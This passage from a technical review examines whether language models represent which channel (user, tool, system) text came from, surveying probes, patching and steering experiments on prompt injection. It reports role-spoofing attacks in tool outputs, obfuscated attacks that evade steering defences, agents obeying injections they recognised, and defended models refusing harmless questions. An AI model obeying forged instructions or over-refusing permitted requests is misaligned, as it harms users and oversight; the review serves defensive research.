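| User | like a user | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Tool | like a user | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| User | like a document | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Tool | like a document | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The two probes are equally good on neutral text, but the usual penalty on large weights favours $w$, which follows the phrasing whenever phrasing and tag disagree. The other probe, $w'$, identifies the tag correctly in every row. Someone who trained only $w$ would see the pattern that Ye and colleagues found, even though the tag can be recovered perfectly from the model's states.

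Real web text varies in style, so training on it penalises some reliance on phrasing. But few web pages read like a language model's reasoning or like someone chatting with an assistant, so training probably did little to stop the probes from relying on those styles.

No probe like $w'$ would exist if $a$ and $b$ pointed in exactly the same direction. Ye and colleagues say that a reasoning tag and a reasoning style map to the same internal feature, but a footnote adds "up to overlapping linear projections", and overlapping directions need not be identical. They have shown that the directions overlap, and that a single direction fitted to differences between tags does not isolate the tag.

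The tag also had a visible effect in their own results. Moving the users' messages from user tags to tool tags lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points and raised Toolness by 6 to 15. These averages over tokens don't show how consistent the shift was. A small shift in nearly every token would be enough to identify the channel of a whole message, while a larger one that varied with the wording might not be. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also implies that the exact states under the two tags differ, but not by how much.

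### A probe trained on conflicts

We could settle the question by training a probe on text whose style and tag conflict. The training set would contain real user messages, tool outputs and model reasoning, each under every tag, with the tag as the label. The test set would need new texts, preferably in a style absent from training. High accuracy would show that the channel is linearly readable however the text is phrased. If accuracy were low, we would next try a more flexible probe. This experiment should take little work, since Ye and colleagues already ran 200 conversations under both correct and incorrect tags and would mainly have to fit new probes to the resulting states.

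No one appears to have published this test. Yu and colleagues did something similar when they crossed quotation marks with instruction-or-data status, but their labels did not concern the channel. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) trained probes on prompts with conflicting instructions from different roles. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting, and most of the improvement came in roughly the first ten layers. However, they predicted which instruction the model would obey, so if a model recognised the system prompt but followed the user, the correct label would be "user".

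In the closest work, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) trained linear role probes on conversations made of random tokens, so the training text had tags but no style. They flagged an attack whenever the probe assigned part of a tool output to the user, which separated clean examples from attacks almost perfectly.

The detector gets that result because the probe misidentifies the channel of the injected text, while the software's record has the correct one. A probe that always recovered the true channel would always match the record, so the detector would never raise an alarm. For security, a probe that makes the same mistakes as the model can therefore be more useful than one that reads the tag correctly.

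Edelman and colleagues also found that style is only one of the cues involved. They asked models who had sent a message that contained either misleading content with no formatting or random text with misleading formatting. Every model was often wrong in both cases, but some relied more on content and others more on formatting. The paper's main attacks imitate both, so we can't tell from the detection result alone which one the probe relied on.

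The correct rule is to look back to the latest genuine role tag. Edelman and colleagues note that this is simple enough for a two-layer transformer to do. But in ordinary training conversations, guessing from the style or from something that looks like a message boundary works almost as well, so training does little to favour the correct rule.

Removing one unreliable cue may just make the model depend more on another. In a toy version of the training process, Edelman and colleagues found that a model at first relied mostly on content, and that training it to resist misleading content made it more vulnerable to misleading formatting. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content likewise left it vulnerable to attacks that used formatting.

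Current commercial models have the same weakness. Using office tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents, Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carried out a harmful task when the user requested it and when the request came from a forged user message in a tool output. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried out the forged requests 63% to 104% as often as the real ones. In these tests the attacker could insert any text into the tool output, which many real tools would not allow.

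### Position as a sign of authority

System prompts nearly always come first, so a model could learn to recognise them by position. To test this, Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. Untagged text near the start scored close to 100% Systemness, and the score fell steadily as the text went on. The real system prompt scored only about 5%. They only ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, and their probe might again have missed a trace of the tag that another probe would find.

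Position seems to matter for behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave the same model 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 when predicting from token count.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* traced the same behavior to training. Models fine-tuned to separate a trusted role from an untrusted one learned two shortcuts: the kind of task each role usually contained, and closeness to the beginning of the text. Adding suitable training examples reduced each shortcut, but the paper argues that this approach leads to an endless cycle of finding and patching new ones.

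Models trained to resist prompt injection can learn the reverse rule and treat late text as suspicious. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 model refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4%. After fine-tuning with a defence called StruQ, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%. A Mistral model with another defence, SecAlign, refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. Both questions came from the same person with the same authority, so the defended models were not using the source to decide which question to refuse.

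Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", also raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. This kind of defence would do well on a standard set of attacks but still refuse an employee's request to summarise an email and then draft a reply.

### What injection probes respond to

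Most probes built for security predict whether the text an agent has just read contains an injected command, not which role the text has. This is closer to predicting instruction-or-data status than the channel. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared the two approaches on 2,000 attacks per model, placed inside a passage that the prompt labelled as external content. It measured how well each method distinguished attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and reported results separately for successful and failed attacks. The role probe's score was the Systemness of the text.

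| Method | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Injection probe (PIShield) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention to the trusted task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Measured by AUROC, the injection probe was best at detecting attacks that the model ignored. The role probe did better on attacks that succeeded, which supports the link between perceived role and success in two models that Ye and colleagues had not studied. The best predictor of success was how far the model's attention had moved away from the trusted task. A score from one of these methods is therefore poor evidence about what another measures.

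Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed how an injection probe can score well without detecting injections. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open models and read the hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply. A standard test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same runs. These moments also differ in other ways, because injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer.

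Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier without using the model or the words. Its only inputs were seven numbers, four for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths. In the standard test, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. With the four position numbers alone, it reached 0.80 to 0.86 in applications that the training data covered.

They then built comparisons without those clues. For the email that asks the agent to delete a database, a "clean twin" would be the same point in the same task without the request. A "look-alike" would keep the formatting but replace the request with a harmless notice, such as a meeting change. Against clean twins, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so the probe had learned something about the injection. But at its default threshold, it flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

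### Training with matched examples

Kale and Vishwanath tried to fix this by adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as negative examples, and attacks without the special formatting as positive ones. With the classifier unchanged, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. False alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%.

| Test, with the median over six models | Standard data | With matched examples |
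|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged, familiar applications | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged, familiar applications | 95% | 11% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged, familiar applications | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twins flagged, new applications | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged, new applications | 81% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks flagged, new applications | 89% | 58% |

Matching mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a separate comparison, adding twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Probes trained with twins but no look-alikes still flagged 89% of look-alikes, and probes trained with look-alikes but no twins flagged 37% of twins. Each kind of example mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove, much as balancing a table of tags and styles separates only the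 properties we balance.

In applications it had never seen, the improved probe missed many more unformatted attacks at the default threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Its advantage also depends on where the threshold is set. When Kale and Vishwanath chose thresholds that flagged only 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, a standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved one caught 74%. A threshold this strict excludes most clean twins, so the shortcut does less harm.

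They also trained a classifier on only the words of the latest tool output. On the matched examples, it distinguished the formatted attacks from their twins with an AUROC of 0.99, about as well as the best probes. A probe's high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that the model itself represents the command as unauthorised, because the wording alone is enough to tell the two apart. The probe did better on unformatted attacks in new applications, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the word classifier. Even there, the attack and its twin came through the same tool, so neither classifier was decoding the channel.

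A still simpler control, scrambled text, can expose the same problem. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe on an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The probe separated injections from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC for separating injections from scrambled text was 0.489, no better than guessing. The test used only 20 injections, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the probe had evidently not learned what an injection means.

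### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

Probes can also learn which dataset a text came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, using about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so for those eleven, any feature that identified the dataset also revealed the label.

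The usual test sets aside a random part of the data, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin instead held out whole datasets, one at a time, and trained on the rest. This lowered the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.996 to 0.912, and the drop across four models ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results for individual datasets were erratic. Probes detected 98.9% of one set of attacks on agents from the states of Llama-3.1-8B, but none from those of Qwen-3.5-2B.

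A linear classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This calls for caution in using document identity as an auxiliary variable for ICA, because the distributions of states from different collections may barely overlap.

Removing information about the dataset did not solve the problem. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The deletion probably failed because the directions for dataset and malice overlap, as those for tag and style seem to. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

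Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could take their place. The task was also to recognise malice, so the numbers don't carry over to role probes, but the same test applies to them. A role probe should have to work on a chat format, set of tools or collection of documents it wasn't trained on before we trust it to identify the source.

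### Typos and the choice of token

Some probes fail because of the token position they read. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe for malicious prompts on the last token of the user's message. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. After the researchers added about three ordinary typos to each message, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting only the AUROC would have hidden the problem.

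A single typo rotated the hidden state at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that effect remained ten tokens later. David and colleagues therefore appended a short fixed text after the message and read the probe there, using a temporary copy of the model's cached states so that the model's answer would not change. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Averaging the last 16 tokens worked nearly as well, but still lost about 4.5 points when typos affected every second word. They ran the probe tests only on Llama-3.1-8B.

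The repair may matter less for a probe at the pre-action token, which comes after the message ends. It matters more for role probes that read the words of a command directly, although no one seems to have measured how typos affect Userness.

The effect also depends on what the appended text asks for. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested several versions, leaving out one dataset at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking it to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, raised it by 3.6. An unrelated fact about the ocean had no effect. Gemma-4-12B also gained about as much from the unexplained labels as from "malicious" and "benign", although the unrelated fact helped it a little too. Qwen3.5-9B gained little from either pair of labels.

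We could use the same method for provenance by appending a question about who sent the latest instruction and taking the probe's reading after that question. If accuracy improved, we would also have to try meaningless labels, because classifying by any label might explain the gain.

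## Whether the model acts on the source signal a probe reads

An accurate probe shows that a state contains information about the source, but later layers may not use that information. To find out, we have to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Yu and colleagues both probed the state and changed it, but their label was whether text was an instruction or data, not which channel it came from.

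They wrote 60 commands into six families of paraphrases, each as an instruction and as data, with and without quotation marks. This gave 1,440 prompts for each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probes read the pre-action token. A comparison classifier saw only seven surface features, such as length, position and punctuation. These are the AUROCs:

| Test | Qwen states | Llama states | Surface features |
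|---|---|---|---|
| New commands | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New family of paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Quotation marks reversed between training and test | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |

Quotation marks and length therefore don't explain the probes' success. The wording might, because the surface classifier wasn't given the verbs, such as "execute" and "summarize", that distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Holding out a family of paraphrases makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The user's verb determines the command's status in these prompts, so a probe that reads the verb can classify the command correctly. But it may be detecting only what the user asked for, even if the model hasn't attached any status to the command itself.

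### Swapping one coordinate

To test the effect on behaviour, Yu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies all or part of a state from one run of the model into another. They paired 100 requests about the weather with 100 requests for a calculation, and the model had to answer with the name of the right tool. In each pair, they copied from the weather run into the calculation run.

At each layer they computed a role direction $d$, the unit vector that points from the average state of the data prompts to the average state of the instruction prompts. They then gave the recipient state $h$ the donor's coordinate along $d$ and left the rest alone:

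$$h' = h + d\,d^\top(h^D - h).$$

If $d = (1, 0)$, the recipient is (2, 5) and the donor is (−1, 3), the patched vector is (−1, 5). A control patch copied everything except the coordinate along $d$, which gives (2, 3) in this example. The table shows how far each patch on Qwen moved the logits (the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities) towards the weather tool, and how often it flipped the model's choice.

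| Layer | Shift, whole state | Shift, role coordinate | Flips, role coordinate | Flips, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 34.42 | 28.51 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 41.05 | 33.26 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 47.11 | 38.64 | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the status becomes readable several layers before edits along its direction have much effect. But replacing the whole state at layer 16 doesn't change any choices either, so the lack of an effect in early layers is not specific to the role. The likely reason is that the patch changes only the last token, and later layers can still fetch the original request from earlier tokens.

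The strong effect in later layers is also hard to interpret. Swapping the value along this one direction produces about four-fifths of the shift that swapping the whole state produces, so the value must differ a good deal between the weather request and the calculation request. Yet both requests are authorised instructions, and a direction that measured only status should have about the same value in both. One possible explanation is that instruction prompts prepare the model to carry out a task and data prompts prepare it to write a summary, so the direction partly reflects the coming output. Yu and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity to a direction, and say that it doesn't establish how an unmodified model uses that direction.

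### Editing states during attacks

Yu and colleagues then studied attacks in AgentDojo. They first swapped whole states between matched runs in which the model had either followed the attack (hijacked runs) or resisted it. At layer 20, putting states from hijacked runs into resisted runs raised the attacks' success rate to 65.4%, and the reverse swap lowered it to 15.2% in hijacked runs. Such a swap transfers everything that differs between the two runs, not just the role.

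They also tested edits that need no donor run. For a unit direction $d$, they changed the state to

$$h - \lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\; h\cdot d - \mu\big)\,d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ on harmless prompts. A state is left alone unless it lies further along $d$ than the harmless average. On 240 attacks in the simulated Slack workspace, they compared several directions at $\lambda = 32$.

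| Edit to Qwen's states | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Role direction from the controlled prompts | 33.8% |
| Random direction | 34.2% |
| Average hijacked state minus average resisted state, from other Slack runs | 21.2% |

The role direction changed nearly every tool choice in the controlled test but made almost no difference here. The direction that helped came from comparing attacks that worked with attacks that failed. It may represent the decision to comply, or some other difference between the two groups, so its success is weak evidence that the model acts on the source.

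The strength of the edit matters too. With $\lambda = 1$, a state that exceeds the harmless average by 0.5 would return to the average. With $\lambda = 32$, it ends up 15.5 below the average, which may be far outside the range the model normally produces. The random direction is also a weaker control than it looks. The size of each edit depends on how far the state exceeds the average along the chosen direction, and this excess is probably small along a random direction. If so, the random edits were much smaller than the edits they were compared with.

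The effect of the edit depended heavily on its position. In a separate set of 96 Qwen runs, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time without an edit, 31.3% with an edit at the pre-action token and 28.1% with an edit at the injected words. An edit at a random token left the rate at 83.3%. Moving the pre-action edit from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the rate to 54.2%, and to 84.1% in runs that reached at least a third step. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 kept the rate at 32.3%. This suggests that in longer runs the model takes in the attack again from positions that a single edit doesn't change.

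### Readable across channels, but not editable in the same way

Yu and colleagues use "channel" for the setting an attack comes from: a controlled tool output, the Slack workspace, or memory that persists between tasks. When they removed the directions in Qwen's states that best identify this setting, the AUROC for instruction-or-data status fell only from 0.972 to 0.958, on 120 examples. The role direction is at 81.2 degrees to the removed subspace, so only about 2% of the direction's squared length lies in that subspace.

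A single edit did not work in every setting. The tool-output direction cut the success rate of attacks through controlled tools from 85.2% to 15.4%, but left attacks through Slack and memory close to their original rates. A direction estimated from memory prompts cut the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%, but had little effect on attacks through tool outputs.

The edits also help little when the attacker changes approach. On Llama, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. On Qwen, editing along the tool-output direction cut the success rate of plainly worded attacks from 85.1% to 8.5%, but cut that of obfuscated attacks only from 74.2% to 62.1%. A new direction estimated from obfuscated examples lowered the latter rate to 34.2%. The obfuscated attacks were evidently still distinguishable in the model's states, but along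 a different direction.

### Attacks that the model recognises and follows

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related gap between what a probe can read and what an agent does. Their probe predicts exposure, which means that the latest tool result contains an injected command, whether or not the agent obeys it. They trained the probe on AgentDojo runs and tested it on applications, attacks and system prompts not used in training. Across eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.934 and 0.979.

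In one test, another language model rewrote attacks until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B. The probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.999, so the signal can be almost perfectly readable while the agent obeys. (The rewriting aimed to fool the agent and never tried to fool the probe.)

Dong and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning at 634 moments when an injection was present and the probe had flagged it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites their finding that the model explicitly recognised the risk in 47.0% of these cases but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it, and that it never mentioned the risk in another 30.9%. Probes on the base versions of two Qwen models reached 0.964 and 0.945, so the recognition doesn't come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

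The probe may not be reading the model's recognition of an attack at all. Its negative examples are other moments in AgentDojo runs, and Kale and Vishwanath did almost as well on that kind of comparison using only position and length. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and unfamiliar tests narrowed as they added data, and took this as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. But a shortcut that works in every application, as position might, would also carry over to the unfamiliar tests. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probe worked best at the second of 32 layers, which is very early for a judgement about an attack. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* raises the same problem for agents that work from screenshots. If the label marks only whether the place for an injection is present, a high score can't show that the model detects malicious instructions.

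The model's reasoning at the 634 moments is better evidence of a gap, because the model wrote about the risk there. Dong and colleagues then used software outside the model to connect the signal to the action. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the software inserts a short passage about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. They compared this with inserting the passage at every turn.

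| Model | Attacks succeeding: no defence / always inserted / inserted on a flag | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence / always inserted / inserted on a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 3.6% / 2.9% | 65.6% / 54.3% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 92.4% / 82.4% / 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 7.0% / 7.0% | 70.6% / 56.0% / 66.8% |

The inserted reasoning stops the attacks about as well without the probe. The probe limits the damage to ordinary tasks because most of them don't trigger the insertion. The software acts on the probe's signal, so none of this requires the network to use it.

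Dong and colleagues also looked for differences between models that resist attacks and models that don't. For each of 128 statements, they started the model's reasoning with a question that offered the statement and its opposite, and measured which one the model preferred. They then compared these preferences with the probe's scores and the true labels. The statement "Prompt-injection risk is present" was never the best match. In the three models that attackers hijacked least often, the best match was always a statement about injected instructions influencing the response the model was planning. Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against these three models and 13.6% against the other five. This fits the idea that the signal helps when it reaches the model's planning of its next action, though eight models are too few to establish it.

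### Detectors of successful and failed attacks

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared the exposure probe with four other detectors, including the role probe, the injection probe and the attention measure described earlier. The attention measure takes the attention that selected heads pay at the last token to the trusted task, $A_T$, and to the untrusted text, $A_U$, and computes

$$1 - \frac{A_T}{A_T + A_U}.$$

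With $A_T = 0.2$ and $A_U = 0.6$, the score is 0.75. The fifth detector looks for attack-related concepts by translating the model's states into words the model might be about to produce. For each detector, the table gives the AUROC on successful attacks minus the AUROC on failed ones.

| Detector | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Attention diverted from the trusted task | +0.259 | +0.251 |
| Role probe | +0.190 | +0.046 |
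| Exposure probe | +0.061 | +0.239 |
| Attack-related concepts | −0.096 | −0.269 |
| Injection probe | −0.261 | −0.159 |

All five detectors show the same pattern on both models. The paper's explanation is that blatant attacks are easy for the model both to recognise and to refuse, so signals of recognition are strongest when attacks fail. Diverted attention is closer to what we want to know, because a model can't carry out an instruction without reading it. The paper also cites Qin and colleagues, who trained one detector on whether an injection was present and another on whether the attack succeeded. The first detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 but predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second.

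The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and length. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks had first failed, and the researchers then strengthened them by adding text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. A detector that responded to this added text would seem to track success. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks had been strengthened this way, so the added text is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

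The exposure probe also did much worse here than in its original setting, with overall AUROCs of 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. The researchers had trained it on AgentDojo runs but applied it to single prompts with the untrusted text inside the user's message. If it measured only exposure, it should have scored successful and failed attacks about equally, because both expose the model to an injection.

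### Why a direction that predicts may not steer

Three directions are easy to confuse. Suppose that changing the role from tool to user moves the average state by $\delta$. If the states under each role are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The probe's direction $w$ differs from $\delta$ whenever the noise in different entries is correlated in a way that helps the probe. The model's behaviour depends on another direction, $g$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each entry of the state.

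Take a state with two entries, both with variance one and with a correlation of 0.9, and let $\delta = (1, 0)$. The role affects only the first entry. The second entry tells us nothing about the role by itself, but it shares most of the first entry's noise, so the probe subtracts 0.9 times the second entry, which gives $w \propto (1, -0.9)$. Now let the output respond to the entries with $g = (0.9, 1)$. Changing the role changes the output by

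$$g \cdot \delta = 0.9.$$

Adding the probe's direction to the state changes the output by

$$g \cdot w = 0.9 - 0.9 = 0,$$

even though it raises the probe's own score by 1.81. An experimenter who steered along $w$ would see the perceived role change and the behaviour stay the same, and might conclude that the model doesn't use the role. In this example it does. Steering along $\delta$, the difference between the averages, would have revealed the effect.

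A probe can predict the model's behaviour from an entry the model doesn't use. Suppose the state stores the role in two identical entries and later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second entry predicts behaviour perfectly, because the two entries always agree in ordinary text, but changing the second entry does nothing. Editing along a direction that plays no part in normal operation can also change behaviour, if later layers would respond to an entry that is normally constant. A successful edit therefore shows that the model can respond to a direction, but we would need further evidence that it normally does.

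### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers well may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether behaviour determines a steering vector $v$, which an experimenter multiplies by a strength $\alpha$ and adds to a state. For small $\alpha$, the logits are approximately

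$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the state. If $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. The vectors we can't tell apart from $v$ therefore form the set

$$v + \ker J = \{\,v + v_0 : J v_0 = 0\,\}.$$

For example, suppose the state has two entries and the single output is their sum. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the state raises the output by one. The first two vectors are perpendicular, so an experimenter who found one of them would have no reason to call it the direction of the feature. This ambiguity exists within one fixed model, whereas the linear ambiguity in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues concerns two models with the same outputs.

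The argument depends on $J$ having a null space, which is uncertain for a real model. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a state has entries, so $J$ may well have full rank, in which case only $v_0 = 0$ would qualify. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ must lie in the null space for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is low because the states they collected from 200 prompts varied in only 57 to 139 dimensions. But a direction in which states rarely vary doesn't necessarily have no effect on the output, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the two coincide. In any case, a sample of 200 states can't span more than 200 dimensions.

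They added a random perpendicular vector of the same length to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness. The generated text mostly scored about the same for the trait, which they take as evidence that the original and altered steering vectors are equivalent. As further support, they report that adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did.

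The logits actually count against exact equivalence. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. A vector in the null space would have moved them by zero. The comparison with a random vector doesn't help, because replacing $v$ removes the effect of $v$ and adds the effect of the random vector. If those two effects are roughly perpendicular, the total should be about

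$$\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2} \approx 60,$$

and the measured distance was 57.8. The perpendicular vectors therefore behaved much as ordinary random vectors would.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, and it is enough to be a problem for research on sources. Experiments on prompt injection often record only whether the attack succeeded. Suppose that, near a given state, this result depends on a single number with gradient $g$. Then all vectors $v$ with the same value of $g \cdot v$ have the same effect to first order when added to the state. If the state has 4,096 entries, these vectors fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. The null space of the full Jacobian doesn't matter here, because the experimenter measures one result rather than all the logits.

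Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of assumption that could shrink the set of equivalent vectors:

- **Independent components.** If the state is a fixed linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian components, linear ICA recovers the directions up to order and scale.
- **Sparsity.** If the true vector has few non-zero entries and we observe its effect on enough suitable outputs, we can recover the sparsest vector that fits. A single output isn't enough. In the example above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally sparse.
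- **Several environments.** The true effect has to stay the same across prompts, models or layers while accidental correlations change.
- **Consistency between layers.** If we know how a vector at one layer should map to the next, each layer adds a constraint.

They did not test whether any of these assumptions recovers a unique vector. They did test on new topics and genres, without imposing such an assumption while estimating the vector, and still found similar trait scores for the original and altered vectors.

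For the source of an instruction, the environments look easiest to arrange, since we can vary the application, the attack and the position. But Yu and colleagues found that the vectors that worked in one setting failed in another, so this may not lead to one vector. Assuming independence would run into the problems described earlier, such as correlated roles and topics. ICA also wouldn't show whether the model acts on the source signal, because it finds directions along which the states vary, and a direction can account for much of that variation without affecting the output.

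### A test of the role-confusion account

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes prompt injections to succeed. In a replication posted on LessWrong, Mogford tried to test this by intervening on gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues had studied most closely. The main results were in the same direction as the original paper's. The open question was whether the model acts on what the probe measures, or whether this merely accompanies the real cause of successful injections.

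Mogford used 16 harmful questions, each with an argument in the style of the model's own reasoning and again with a plainer rewording. Adding the probe's reasoning direction to the model's states changed the CoTness without changing the text. When this induced a CoTness of about 93%, the plain version still succeeded only 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the styled version. This looked like evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

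A further control removed the support for that conclusion. Mogford subtracted the average state of refused attacks from that of successful ones, which should give a direction that changes compliance if any direction can. Pushing plain attacks towards compliance changed the number that succeeded from 4 of 16 to 3, and pushing styled attacks towards refusal changed it from 12 to 10. Since even this direction had little effect, the failure of the probe's direction is not evidence about the role.

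Mogford then copied the states of the whole plain argument into the styled run at several layers. Successes fell from 12 of 16 to 4, but a random change of the same size reduced them just as much. An enlarged swap along the role directions also did no better than an enlarged swap along random directions. The steering was too weak to change behaviour, and the patching was so disruptive that its effect can't be attributed to the role.

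Mogford leaned towards the view that the model doesn't act on the role, for two reasons. About 95% of the difference between styled and plain states lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success once the style was held fixed. The first reason is weak evidence because, as the two-entry example above shows, the directions a probe reads needn't be the ones along which a feature changes the state.

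One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and largely agreed about the probe. The author described the directions it finds as "downstream measurements of the internal role feature", not the vector that causes the behaviour. The team had some promising early steering results, but these had not proved robust.

The author defends the causal claim on other grounds, using a method economists use when they can't control a cause directly. The method relies on an instrument, which changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. In the web-page experiment, the instrument is the text around the fixed command, such as a declaration that the command came from a user or a tool. Userness and the attack's success rose together, and the success can't have caused the Userness because the probe reads the model's states before it answers. A hidden common cause would have to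 vary with the real tags when the text is fixed, respond to false declarations, and affect compliance. The author argues that anything fitting this description is the role itself or part of it.

This is a good argument against a confounder in the command's wording, which never changed. It is less convincing about what the declarations do. A false user label might raise the command's status as an instruction by making it look like a new request, without making the model represent a different channel. We could count this as part of the role, but the claim would then be less specific about which internal variable matters. The author concedes that the argument is weaker for the attacks that imitate reasoning, because rewording the text changes many things at once.

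A steering test is more likely to settle whether the model acts on the source signal if its vector is the difference between the average states of the same command after a user declaration and after a tool declaration. In informal tests on gpt-oss-20b, adding this vector raised the success of attacks labelled as tool text far more than adding random vectors did, and subtracting it lowered the success of attacks labelled as user text. This is direct evidence that the declarations work at least partly by changing the command's own states. However, the vector includes everything the declarations change in those states, so it could combine the perceived channel with the command's status as an instruction.

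## Carrying source labels through the network

We can give the model the source of each token directly instead of recovering it from the model's states. The software that assembles the prompt can track which channel each token came through and pass the model a second list alongside the tokens, with one label per token. Someone who writes an email can't set its labels, because the labels aren't made of text.

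When role tags are reliable, source labels add no information, since the latest tag already identifies the channel, but they make that information easier to use. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that only a few tokens in a tagged prompt indicate priority, and they expect this signal to fade over a long text. With a label on every token, the model doesn't need to look back for the tag.

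The labels record only the channel text arrived through, so they can still be wrong about an instruction's authority when a user pastes the email into the chat or tells the agent to follow any instructions the email contains.

### Adding a vector to each token

Wu and colleagues use four learned vectors, one each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. A token $t$ with label $k$ enters the network as

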